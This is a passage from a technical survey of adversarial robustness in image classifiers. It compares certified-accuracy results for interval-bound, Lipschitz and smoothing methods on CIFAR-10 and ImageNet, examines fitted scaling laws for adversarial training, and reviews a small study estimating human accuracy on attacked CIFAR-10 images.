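If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is about 12 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14. The ℓ2 budget also allows changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, because an attacker can change a single colour value by 36 brightness levels instead of 8. A certified accuracy of 80% at ℓ2 36/255 therefore implies nothing about accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

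Some conversions between norms are valid in one direction. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 108/255 divided by √3,072, which is 1.95/255. The largest Lipschitz network in the table of ℓ2 results below reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 108/255, so it has at least that accuracy at ℓ∞ 1.95/255. Networks trained with interval bounds reach about 65% at ℓ∞ 2/255, so for ℓ∞ budgets of this size, training for ℓ∞ directly is clearly better than converting an ℓ2 certificate.

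### CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm

Mao and colleagues retrained several interval methods with the same network, corrected code and better-tuned settings. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) added newer methods to the comparison. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Year | Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
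|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IBP, improved version | 52.85 | 55.99 | 34.97 | 35.28 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 56.94 | – | 40.39 | – |
| 2023 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.61 | 35.13 | 35.34 |
| 2023 | STAPS | 62.98 | 64.21 | 34.65 | 35.11 |
| 2023 | SortNet with generated images | – | – | 41.78 | – |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 64.41 | 35.44 | 35.41 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 64.60 | – | 35.52 | – |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 65.08 | – | 35.84 | – |

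SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around an attacked image, and STAPS combines this with PGD in the later layers. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, both train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a second network to imitate the teacher while keeping the second network's interval bounds narrow. SortNet is a Lipschitz network. The 41.78% figure comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023).

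At 2/255, the large gain came when researchers stopped training on the interval loss alone. Since SABR, published certified accuracy has risen by only 2.2 points, and tuning may explain some of that rise. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it reached 59.80% instead of the published 64.60%.

At 8/255, the certified accuracy of interval methods has barely improved. The published figures rose by 0.87 points between 2021 and 2026, while the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points. SortNet remains several points ahead, and its best result is from 2023. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at this budget therefore has a true robust accuracy between 41.78% and the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues measured with AutoAttack.

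Better proofs for the existing networks would close very little of this gap. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 35.84% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, so a better proof could add at most 0.85 points. Its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same seven-layer architecture, scores 41.99% under AutoAttack and 73.55% on clean images, where AD-CERT scores 53.69%. Training for provability thus lowered accuracy by about 5 points under attack and 20 on clean images. The remaining 32 points, from the teacher's accuracy under attack to the 73.71% record, are the difference between a small network and a very large one trained on 300 million generated images.

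However, adversarial training alone does not produce networks whose robustness can be proved. For each of these teachers, the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm

Certified accuracy has risen much more at the ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The next table shows a selection of the Lipschitz networks that *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares on CIFAR-10.

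| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | No | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
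| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The networks differ mainly in how they keep each layer's constant at 1, but most of the gain from 62.6% to 78.3% must come from larger networks, generated images and better training. A 2025 comparison combined all three with the SOC layers from 2021, and the resulting network of 83 million parameters reached 78.2%, only 0.1 points below BRONet.

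Smoothing led early on at larger ℓ2 budgets. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that the original 2019 method certifies 61.0% at a budget of 0.25 and 43.0% at 0.5. LipNeXt now certifies 68.6% at 72/255 (about 0.28), which beats that method's result at 0.25. Smoothing has also improved. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that diffusion models misestimate the added noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Its method trains the classifier to withstand this shift, and the paper claims the best ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

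On ImageNet, Lipschitz networks are still behind the smoothing results of 2019.

| Year | Method | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Randomized smoothing | – | 49% | 37% |
| 2023 | LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 35.0% | – | 14.2% |
| 2025 | BRONet, 86 million, generated images | 40.7% | – | – |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 41.2% | – | 22.4% |

A certificate at radius 0.5 also covers radius 36/255, so the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy there is at least 49%, compared with 41.2% for a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters. Smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, however, because it holds only with high probability, while a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic. Smoothing also usually takes several thousand classifications per image instead of one, so the Lipschitz network may be more useful in a system that must answer quickly, despite its lower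 certified accuracy.

These guarantees also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that revealed exploitable errors in GloRo, a program for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, a model for handwritten digits had a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images than this figure allows. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision arithmetic, which makes its guarantee depend on rounding throughout the process, though they do not claim to have found an error in it.

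### Proved limits and their assumptions

Verifiers often replace each ReLU with a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, because the resulting problem is much easier to solve. Suppose a neuron's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. ReLU outputs 0 at −1 and 1 at 1, so the region must also contain the midpoint between those two points, which is an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, even though ReLU actually outputs 0 there. A verifier that treats each neuron separately must therefore allow for outputs that the network can't produce, however long the verifier runs. Researchers call this the convex-relaxation barrier.

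Branch and bound, which the best verifiers use, avoids the barrier by dividing the problem into cases. If it splits the neuron's range at zero, ReLU is a straight line on each side, so the convex region is exact. Each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with network size. Lipschitz networks and smoothing don't relax individual neurons, so the barrier doesn't apply to them.

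Tighter relaxations do not always help in training either. In Mao and colleagues' tests, CROWN-IBP, which tightens the interval bounds, reaches 57.11% at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, it reaches 32.59%, compared with 35.28% for IBP. Earlier studies attribute this to loss functions that change abruptly when the parameters change slightly, which makes them hard to minimize.

Smoothing has a different limit, which is that it certifies only small changes under the ℓ∞ norm. The 2019 smoothing paper proves that Gaussian noise certifies all changes up to a certain ℓ2 length, R, and no others. A change to d colour values can have an ℓ2 length √d times its largest entry, so the certified ℓ∞ budget is R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 gives an ℓ∞ budget of only about 1.5/255. Certifying 8/255 at σ = 0.25 would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to get the same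 label, and a tester would need trillions of copies to confirm it. For ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide, the usual budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but the 2019 classifier's certified accuracy had already fallen to 12% at a radius of 3.0.

More pixels do not necessarily make this worse, because larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, as the same paper notes. If σ can rise in proportion to image width, R and √d rise together and the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. The proof also assumes that the tester uses no information about the base classifier except its vote shares. Interval bounds and SortNet use the network's structure, so this limit does not apply to them.

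*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves a limit on what robust classifiers can learn from training examples. In its artificial problem, a secret rule determines each input's label from many coordinates, each +1 or −1. One further coordinate gives the label directly, but its value is tiny. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny coordinate and is always right. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the secret rule. The training examples provide no information about how the rule labels combinations they do not include.

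With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of the large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so average robust accuracy stays below 51% for any learning method, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The proof assumes that the labeling rule may be arbitrary, which is surely not true for images of real objects such as frogs and trucks.

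CIFAR-10 does share one feature with this problem: much of what ordinary networks learn from is small enough for an attacker to erase. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy.

Transformers have the highest attack-tested scores reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they are hard to certify because standard attention, which combines information from different patches of an image, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt keeps the transformer's general design but replaces attention with a simple shift of features between neighbouring positions.

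### Scaling data and network size

More data has raised certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Adding compute without adding data helped much less, and those gains levelled off. One network reached almost 100% certified accuracy on its training images even at a radius of 1, so the networks were large enough for the task, but it did much worse on new images.

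Generated images raise certified accuracy, but by less than this rule would predict. *Raising the Bar* added one to ten million of them to the 50,000 real images, or between four and eight doublings. At 5 points per doubling, accuracy would have risen by at least 20 points, but its 69.05% at ℓ2 36/255 was 3.95 points above the best earlier result. At ℓ∞ 8/255, SortNet gained 1.39 points. Later networks gained more at ℓ2 36/255, with increases of 7.7 points for BRONet and 6.0 for LipNeXt.

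*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so hard examples take up less of the network's capacity. It also found that training on generated images alone lowers certified accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues found that leaving out the real images made almost no difference to accuracy under attack.

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on network size. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, further increases in LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, so size helped only with enough data. They also tested 32-layer networks on 400 of ImageNet's classes at an ℓ2 budget of 1. As the number of parameters doubled four times, from 64 million to about a billion, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped less,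 and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

Nobody seems to have fitted a scaling law that relates certified accuracy to network size, data and compute together. The closest result is from Prach and Lampert, who observed that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the amount of data. A rule like 5 points per doubling of data applies in the middle of such a curve, which is nearly straight, but is little help in predicting where the curve will flatten.

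On the full ImageNet at a budget of 1, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points. If every further doubling added as much, matching the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 would take about 11 more doublings, to over four trillion parameters. One doubling is weak evidence for this projection, but it suggests that Lipschitz networks are unlikely to match smoothing on ImageNet through size alone. Hu and colleagues name training on large collections of captioned images as future work.

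## How scaling laws for adversarial training are fitted

Researchers have fitted at least two scaling laws to accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, one in December 2023 and one in 2024. Their predictions of what more compute can achieve differ greatly, mainly because only the later study let the number and quality of training images increase.

### The cost of one training step

Fitting such a scaling law requires training many networks, and adversarial training greatly increases the compute each one needs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, each of which runs one image through the network once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes if it computes gradients for the network's parameters, and about as much as one if it computes them only for the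 image. Ordinary training therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per image. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes nine times as much.

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the image | 20 |
| The network's output on the clean image, which the attack needs | 1 |
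| Outputs on the clean and the attacked image, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the parameters, covering both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

A forward pass through a WideResNet-70-16 takes 77.6 billion FLOPs, so one adversarial training step takes about 2.1 trillion FLOPs per image. A run that processes 100 million images, as the 2023 record run did, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Using one attack step instead of ten would reduce the total from 27 forward passes to 9. However, models trained with such fast methods are less robust, and training sometimes collapses. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that had failed in half of its runs. With the safeguard, a small network, ResNet18, reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that does better is a multi-step one that uses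 several times as much compute.

### Why robust networks need more images

Adversarial training also needs more examples than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, scattered around a centre μ for one class and −μ for the other. The entries of μ are typically about 1 in size, while the random scatter σ of each number is much larger, about d^(1/4). A single number is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all d together identify it reliably.

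A single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new, unaltered examples correctly. The classifier multiplies each number in a new example by the matching number in the labelled one, adds up the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. The shared centre contributes about d to this sum, while the random scatter mostly cancels out.

An attacker can stop it from cancelling. By moving every number by ε in the harmful direction, the attacker lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the classifier's weights, which is roughly εσd because most of each weight is scatter. Averaging n labelled examples divides the scatter by √n, so the attack fails once εσd/√n is smaller than d. This requires about

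$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method has an expected robust accuracy close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows with √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. This is not an estimate for CIFAR-10 itself, because the proof leaves out constant factors and real photographs do not scatter around two centres. The researchers did find the expected gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10, where their WideResNet correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was about 90% and the gap was small. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white,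 and in a second artificial problem where each number could take only two values, rounding the inputs removed the need for extra examples.

The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and a part that measures whether an attack changes the network's answer. The second part can be estimated without knowing the correct answer, which helps explain why unlabelled photographs and generated images have raised CIFAR-10 scores so much. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in simple problems like those above, more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary networks before it begins to shrink. Researchers therefore cannot calculate from theory how much another million CIFAR-10 images would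 help, and have had to measure it.

### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which is the number of combinations of the following choices:

- four sizes of WideResNet, from 36 million to 266 million parameters
- two activation functions, ReLU and a smoother one called GELU
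- the loss of Mądry and colleagues or TRADES
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps during training
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with averaging of the parameters over time
- CIFAR-10's own images, or those plus one million generated ones

The most expensive runs took about a hundred times the compute of the cheapest. The researchers divided this range into 19 bins, kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a power law to those 19 runs:

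$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 50.86\times C^{\,0.01}$$

C is the training compute, probably in teraFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs). The largest runs took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, for which the formula gives 80% if C is in FLOPs and 61% if it is in teraFLOPs. The second figure is close to the 60.14% that the best of the 320 networks scored. The fit accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 runs (R² = 0.76).

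The unit cancels out when the formula compares two amounts of compute. Going from 60% to 70% takes

$$\left(\frac{70}{60}\right)^{1/0.01}=\left(\frac{7}{6}\right)^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{6}$$

times the compute, or about five million times as much. This figure is very fragile, because the exponent has only one significant digit. A value of 0.015 would round to about the same exponent and lower the factor to 29,000, while 0.005 would raise it to about 25 trillion.

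The data could hardly support a more precise exponent. Over the hundredfold range of compute, the fitted curve rises by only 2.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each combination once and reported no confidence intervals. Choosing the best run in each bin also favours lucky runs, especially in bins with many runs.

When the study appeared, published networks had already passed 70%. *Better Diffusion Models* reached 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16, the largest size in the study. It used the same loss and number of attack steps as the study but trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Under the power law, five times the compute should add about one point, but the score was almost 11 points higher than Debenedetti and colleagues got from that network size with their fullest recipe.

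The main difference was in the training images, with 50 million from a newer generator instead of at most one million from an older one. In the researchers' longer runs, the networks saw the same images repeatedly. Their power law therefore describes the gain from adding compute to fixed training recipes, but not the recipe changes that produced much of the progress on the leaderboard. The researchers partly recognise this, as they found that compute helped considerably more in the runs with generated images and recommend further work on additional data.

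Their other results fit this explanation. They trained a separate program to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings, and its predictions were close for the 30% of networks held out from its training. The most useful settings for prediction were whether generated images were used, the loss and the number of parameters. With generated images, the loss and parameter averaging mattered less and network size mattered more.

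### A published score that did not replicate

One of the 320 combinations copied a recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). It used a WideResNet-70-16 with GELU activations, one million generated images, TRADES with ten attack steps, 400 epochs and parameter averaging. The original paper reports 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, although they consulted the published code and repeatedly checked their architecture and settings.

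They suspect that the published methods depend on small details of the training setup. An undetected difference in their own code, which they wrote largely from scratch, could also explain the shortfall, and they accept that an exact reproduction may be possible. Either way, the shortfall of 3.66 points is larger than the 2.7 points that the power law attributes to a hundredfold increase in compute. A forecast based on this law could therefore be wrong by more than the entire measured effect of compute because of an unidentified detail.

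### A formula for network size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the size of the network, the number of images and the quality of those images. They trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on seven grades of generated images. They graded the images by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, which ranged from 1.65 for the best grade to 35.54 for the worst. They made the poor images mostly by running a good diffusion model for fewer steps. Images made with twenty steps had an FID of 1.82, and those made with five had an FID of 35.54.

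Four of the grades had datasets of five sizes, from 5 million to 100 million images, and the other three had datasets of three sizes, up to 30 million. Eight networks on these 29 datasets make 232 combinations, and one further run used 300 million images. Training used almost every image only once, so the number of images also determines the length of training.

The researchers tested each network on CIFAR-10's test images under a 40-step PGD attack and recorded the TRADES loss. To predict this loss, they took a formula from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models:

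$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

- A/N^α is the loss caused by limited network size, where N is the number of parameters. The fitted values are A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so halving this term takes a network about 18 times larger.
- B/D^β is the loss caused by limited data, where D is the number of training images. With B = 9.89 and β = 0.23, halving it takes about 20 times as many images.
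- E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Its fitted value is 0.48.

These values describe images with an FID of 0, which no generator in the study achieved. For real generators, the researchers replace E and B with

$$E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},\qquad B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

As the FID rises from 1.65 to 6.79, E′ rises from 0.56 to 0.67 and B′ falls from 7.5 to 5.6. Poorer images therefore raise the loss that can never be removed, and they shrink the data term, which leaves less loss for additional images to remove. For any network size, the formula gives a loss about 0.06 higher with the poorer images when the dataset has 10 million images and 0.08 higher when it has 100 million, so the penalty for poor quality increases with dataset size.

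Training compute is about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, an estimate that was within 1% of the measured value in all of more than 9,000 measurements. The usual estimate for language models is 6 × N × D, where D counts pieces of text, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, and ordinary training takes as much compute as three forward passes. A WideResNet applies each parameter at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, and 27 forward passes take about 7,800 FLOPs per parameter.

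For a fixed amount of compute C, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The loss L is lowest when network size N grows as C^0.48 and the number of images D grows as C^0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and train on about 3.3 times as many images. Even with the best split between network size and images, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 370 times the compute.

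### From loss to accuracy

A forecast of robust accuracy needs one more step, because the formula predicts only the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of networks trained on their best images:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times L$$

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.98. A loss of 0.73 corresponds to 71.0% accuracy under the PGD attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower.

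If the network and the dataset could grow without limit and the images had an FID of 0, the loss would fall to 0.48 and the accuracy would rise to 89.8%. With an FID of 1.65, the accuracy would be 83.7%. The researchers base their statement that robustness levels off near 90% on the 89.8% figure. Their estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs also depends on this conversion from loss to accuracy.

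However, using the line at a loss of 0.48 extends it far beyond the networks it was fitted to. The formula gives a loss of 0.73 for the largest network trained on 100 million of the best images. The line can't hold for every loss, since it predicts 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and more than 100% below that. A slight bend between 0.73 and 0.48 would move the predicted ceiling by several points, and it could not be detected from the existing runs.

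### Three fits to the same runs

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the three-term formula against two other methods. One of them, the envelope method, takes the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of compute and fits a power law to these points, separately for each grade of images. It uses no formula for N and D and, like the power law of Debenedetti and colleagues, has no term for irreducible loss.

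The other alternative deals with a failure of the three-term formula, which fits poorly when the images with an FID of 35.54 are included. It changes the data term so that poor images stop helping sooner:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}+E'$$

As D grows, B/D approaches zero, but the data term falls only to (Q·FID)^κ. With the fitted values Q = 0.007 and κ = 0.6, this limit is 0.07 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.43 for images with an FID of 35.54. This version describes all seven grades at once.

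The next table compares the three methods at 10²⁵ FLOPs, several thousand times the compute of the largest CIFAR-10 run so far. The accuracies are calculated from the straight line above.

| Method | Loss, FID 1.76 | Accuracy, FID 1.76 | Loss, FID 0 | Accuracy, FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 88% | – | – |
| Three-term formula | 0.61 | 80% | 0.53 | 86% |
| Formula with quality limit | 0.63 | 79% | 0.56 | 84% |

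Bartoldson and colleagues describe the results of the three methods as similar. This is fair for the division of compute, since all three imply that the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on, but less so for the forecasts, which differ by almost ten points for the same images and compute. Most of the difference comes from the envelope method, which has no irreducible loss, so its predicted loss keeps falling. The two formulas with an irreducible loss agree much better but give different values for it. The version with the quality limit puts it at 0.52 for an FID of 0, which would lower the ceiling from 89.8% to 86.8%.

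The choice of runs matters less. The researchers left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because their losses were higher than the formula predicted. This removed 12 of the 40 runs available for fitting the five main constants. Including these runs raised α from 0.24 to 0.25 and E from 0.48 to 0.49. The three-term fit also accurately predicted the losses for two grades of images that the researchers had left out of it.

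### Predictions for new record runs

The more demanding test was to train new networks at the sizes the fits recommended. Two of them, the WideResNet-82-8 and the WideResNet-94-16, beat the 2023 record by about one and three points respectively. The first used no more compute than the record run. The three-term formula also gives a predicted size for each gain. The predictions below assume an FID of 1.65 and subtract one point to convert from PGD to AutoAttack.

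| Network | Parameters | Images processed | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, the 2023 record | 267 million | 100 million | 69.8% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 70.2% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 72.6% | 73.71% |

All three networks did 0.9 to 1.4 points better than predicted. This may be partly because their training data included some of CIFAR-10's real images (one for every seven generated images in the newer runs), whereas the formula was fitted to runs that used only generated images. The formula predicted a gain of just under 3 points from the 2023 record to the largest network, very close to the measured gain of 3.02.

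The result for the smaller network is weaker evidence. The formula predicts that the better split of compute will raise the score by only 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score, and the measured gain was 0.9. The formula also predicts that many splits work almost equally well. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, halving the network and training it on more images takes only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. The result therefore supports training smaller networks on more images but does not show exactly how small they should be. This network, with 79 million parameters and more than 10 million good images, also belongs to the group that the researchers left out of the fit because that group had higher loss, though this network did not.

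The largest network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train, nearly seven times as many as the 2023 record and about six times as many as any of the 232 runs. The formula's prediction was therefore good at about six times the largest amount of compute in its data. The 10³⁰ FLOPs in the researchers' best-known estimate are about 700 million times what that network used.

### Fits for other datasets and networks

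The fitted constants come from WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe vision transformers on ImageNet as an open question. At least the constant for network size probably changes with the architecture, since Wu and colleagues' transformer matched a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. Nobody seems to have published a formula of this type for adversarially trained transformers or for ImageNet.

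Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks of fixed size on increasing numbers of generated images, and the gains in certified accuracy eventually faded. This agrees with the general form of the three-term formula, which predicts the same pattern for accuracy under attack because adding images does not change the term for network size.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also fits a law to its 36 models. It predicts the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration:

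$$\mathrm{ASR}=-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})+137.67$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the rate by 12.5 points, while increasing the number of training images tenfold lowers it by less than half a point. In a simpler fit that ignores model size, ten times as many images appear to lower it by 3.2 points. Larger models usually have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so the apparent effect of data in the simpler fit comes mostly from model size. A scaling law fitted to leaderboard entries could have the same error. Bartoldson and colleagues avoided it by training every network size on every dataset.

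The ImageNet results do not test the CIFAR-10 law, because the ImageNet study altered images with masks, colour shifts, style changes and ordinary damage, without a perturbation budget or gradients, and its models had not been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The ImageNet law also has no term for irreducible error. The study's separate fit for model size reaches a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, so that fit must fail at some smaller size.

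Researchers have also studied scale in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites the image studies for the conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution, at least in computer vision. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reverses the usual design by fixing a target attack success rate of at most 10% and measuring how much adversarial training models of different sizes need to reach it. It therefore fits the amount of training directly and doesn't need a line relating loss to accuracy.

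## How accurate people are on adversarially perturbed images

A forecast of human-level robustness needs an estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports about 90% for CIFAR-10, based on a small study in which three members of the research team labelled the images that their best network had misclassified.

### The study behind the 90% figure

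The network is the WideResNet-94-16 that scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of these images to three people from their group, who labelled them in batches of 100 at home or in the office. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, was the fourth labeller of the attacked images.

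On average, the three people gave the correct label for about 1,675 of the attacked images, or 64%. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly despite the attack. The researchers assumed that people would get all of them right, so their estimate of human accuracy is

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 was right on 1,160 of the attacked images, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

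People can no longer recognise the labelled class in some of the attacked images, and the researchers call these images invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. A single correct answer with low confidence wasn't enough, because it could easily be a lucky guess. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and a majority of the participants chose the same wrong class. The attack added what look like features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The other invalid images show no clear object.

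Removing the invalid images leaves a test of 9,273 images and raises both scores.

| | All images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Human estimate | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Invalid images, whose labels no longer fit, account for 28% of the network's failures. Excluding them hardly changes the gap between the network and people, because people fail on them too. People labelled only about 14% of the invalid images correctly, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing. The average person correctly labelled about 83% of the 1,902 valid images, all of which fooled the network.

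### Problems with the estimate

The attack computed its changes to fool the network, not the people. Bartoldson and colleagues note in a footnote that the human figure indicates how often the correct class is still visible in these images, not how well people would do if someone attacked them. The two scores in each column of the table therefore come from different tests. For networks, it matters a lot whether the attack is computed against the network being tested. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 14 points higher when the attacker had to work from an independently trained copy, a difference almost as large as the gap between the WideResNet and people.

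The assumption about the other 7,371 images also favours people. The estimate falls by 0.74 points for every 1% of these images that people would get wrong, so an error rate of 5% would lower it to 86.8%. The researchers describe their human figures as upper bounds for this reason.

People also make mistakes on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, since the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The three participants were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, and each of them lost at least 21%. They labelled about 89% of the originals correctly if these figures are percentage points, or about 85% if they are relative drops, so they would have got 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images wrong without any attack. The estimated human error of 9.5 points thus includes 3 to 4 points that the attack did not cause. The network, whose clean accuracy is 93.68%, was also wrong on 632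 of these images before the attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged, so some of the 727 "invalid adversarial images" may be unaltered but unclear photographs.

Three people from one research group are a very small sample, even though they knew the dataset well. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) suggests that the choice of people matters most for this kind of image. Its experiments used images generated at the boundaries between a network's categories. People often disagree about such images, and the experiments could steer different people towards different answers.

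A larger study could also handle guessing better. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a "Cannot tell" button next to the class labels. Without that button, participants would have to guess when an image has lost most of its information, and lucky guesses would be counted as recognition. The test also includes unaltered images to check that participants are paying attention.

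### Small effects in forced-choice experiments

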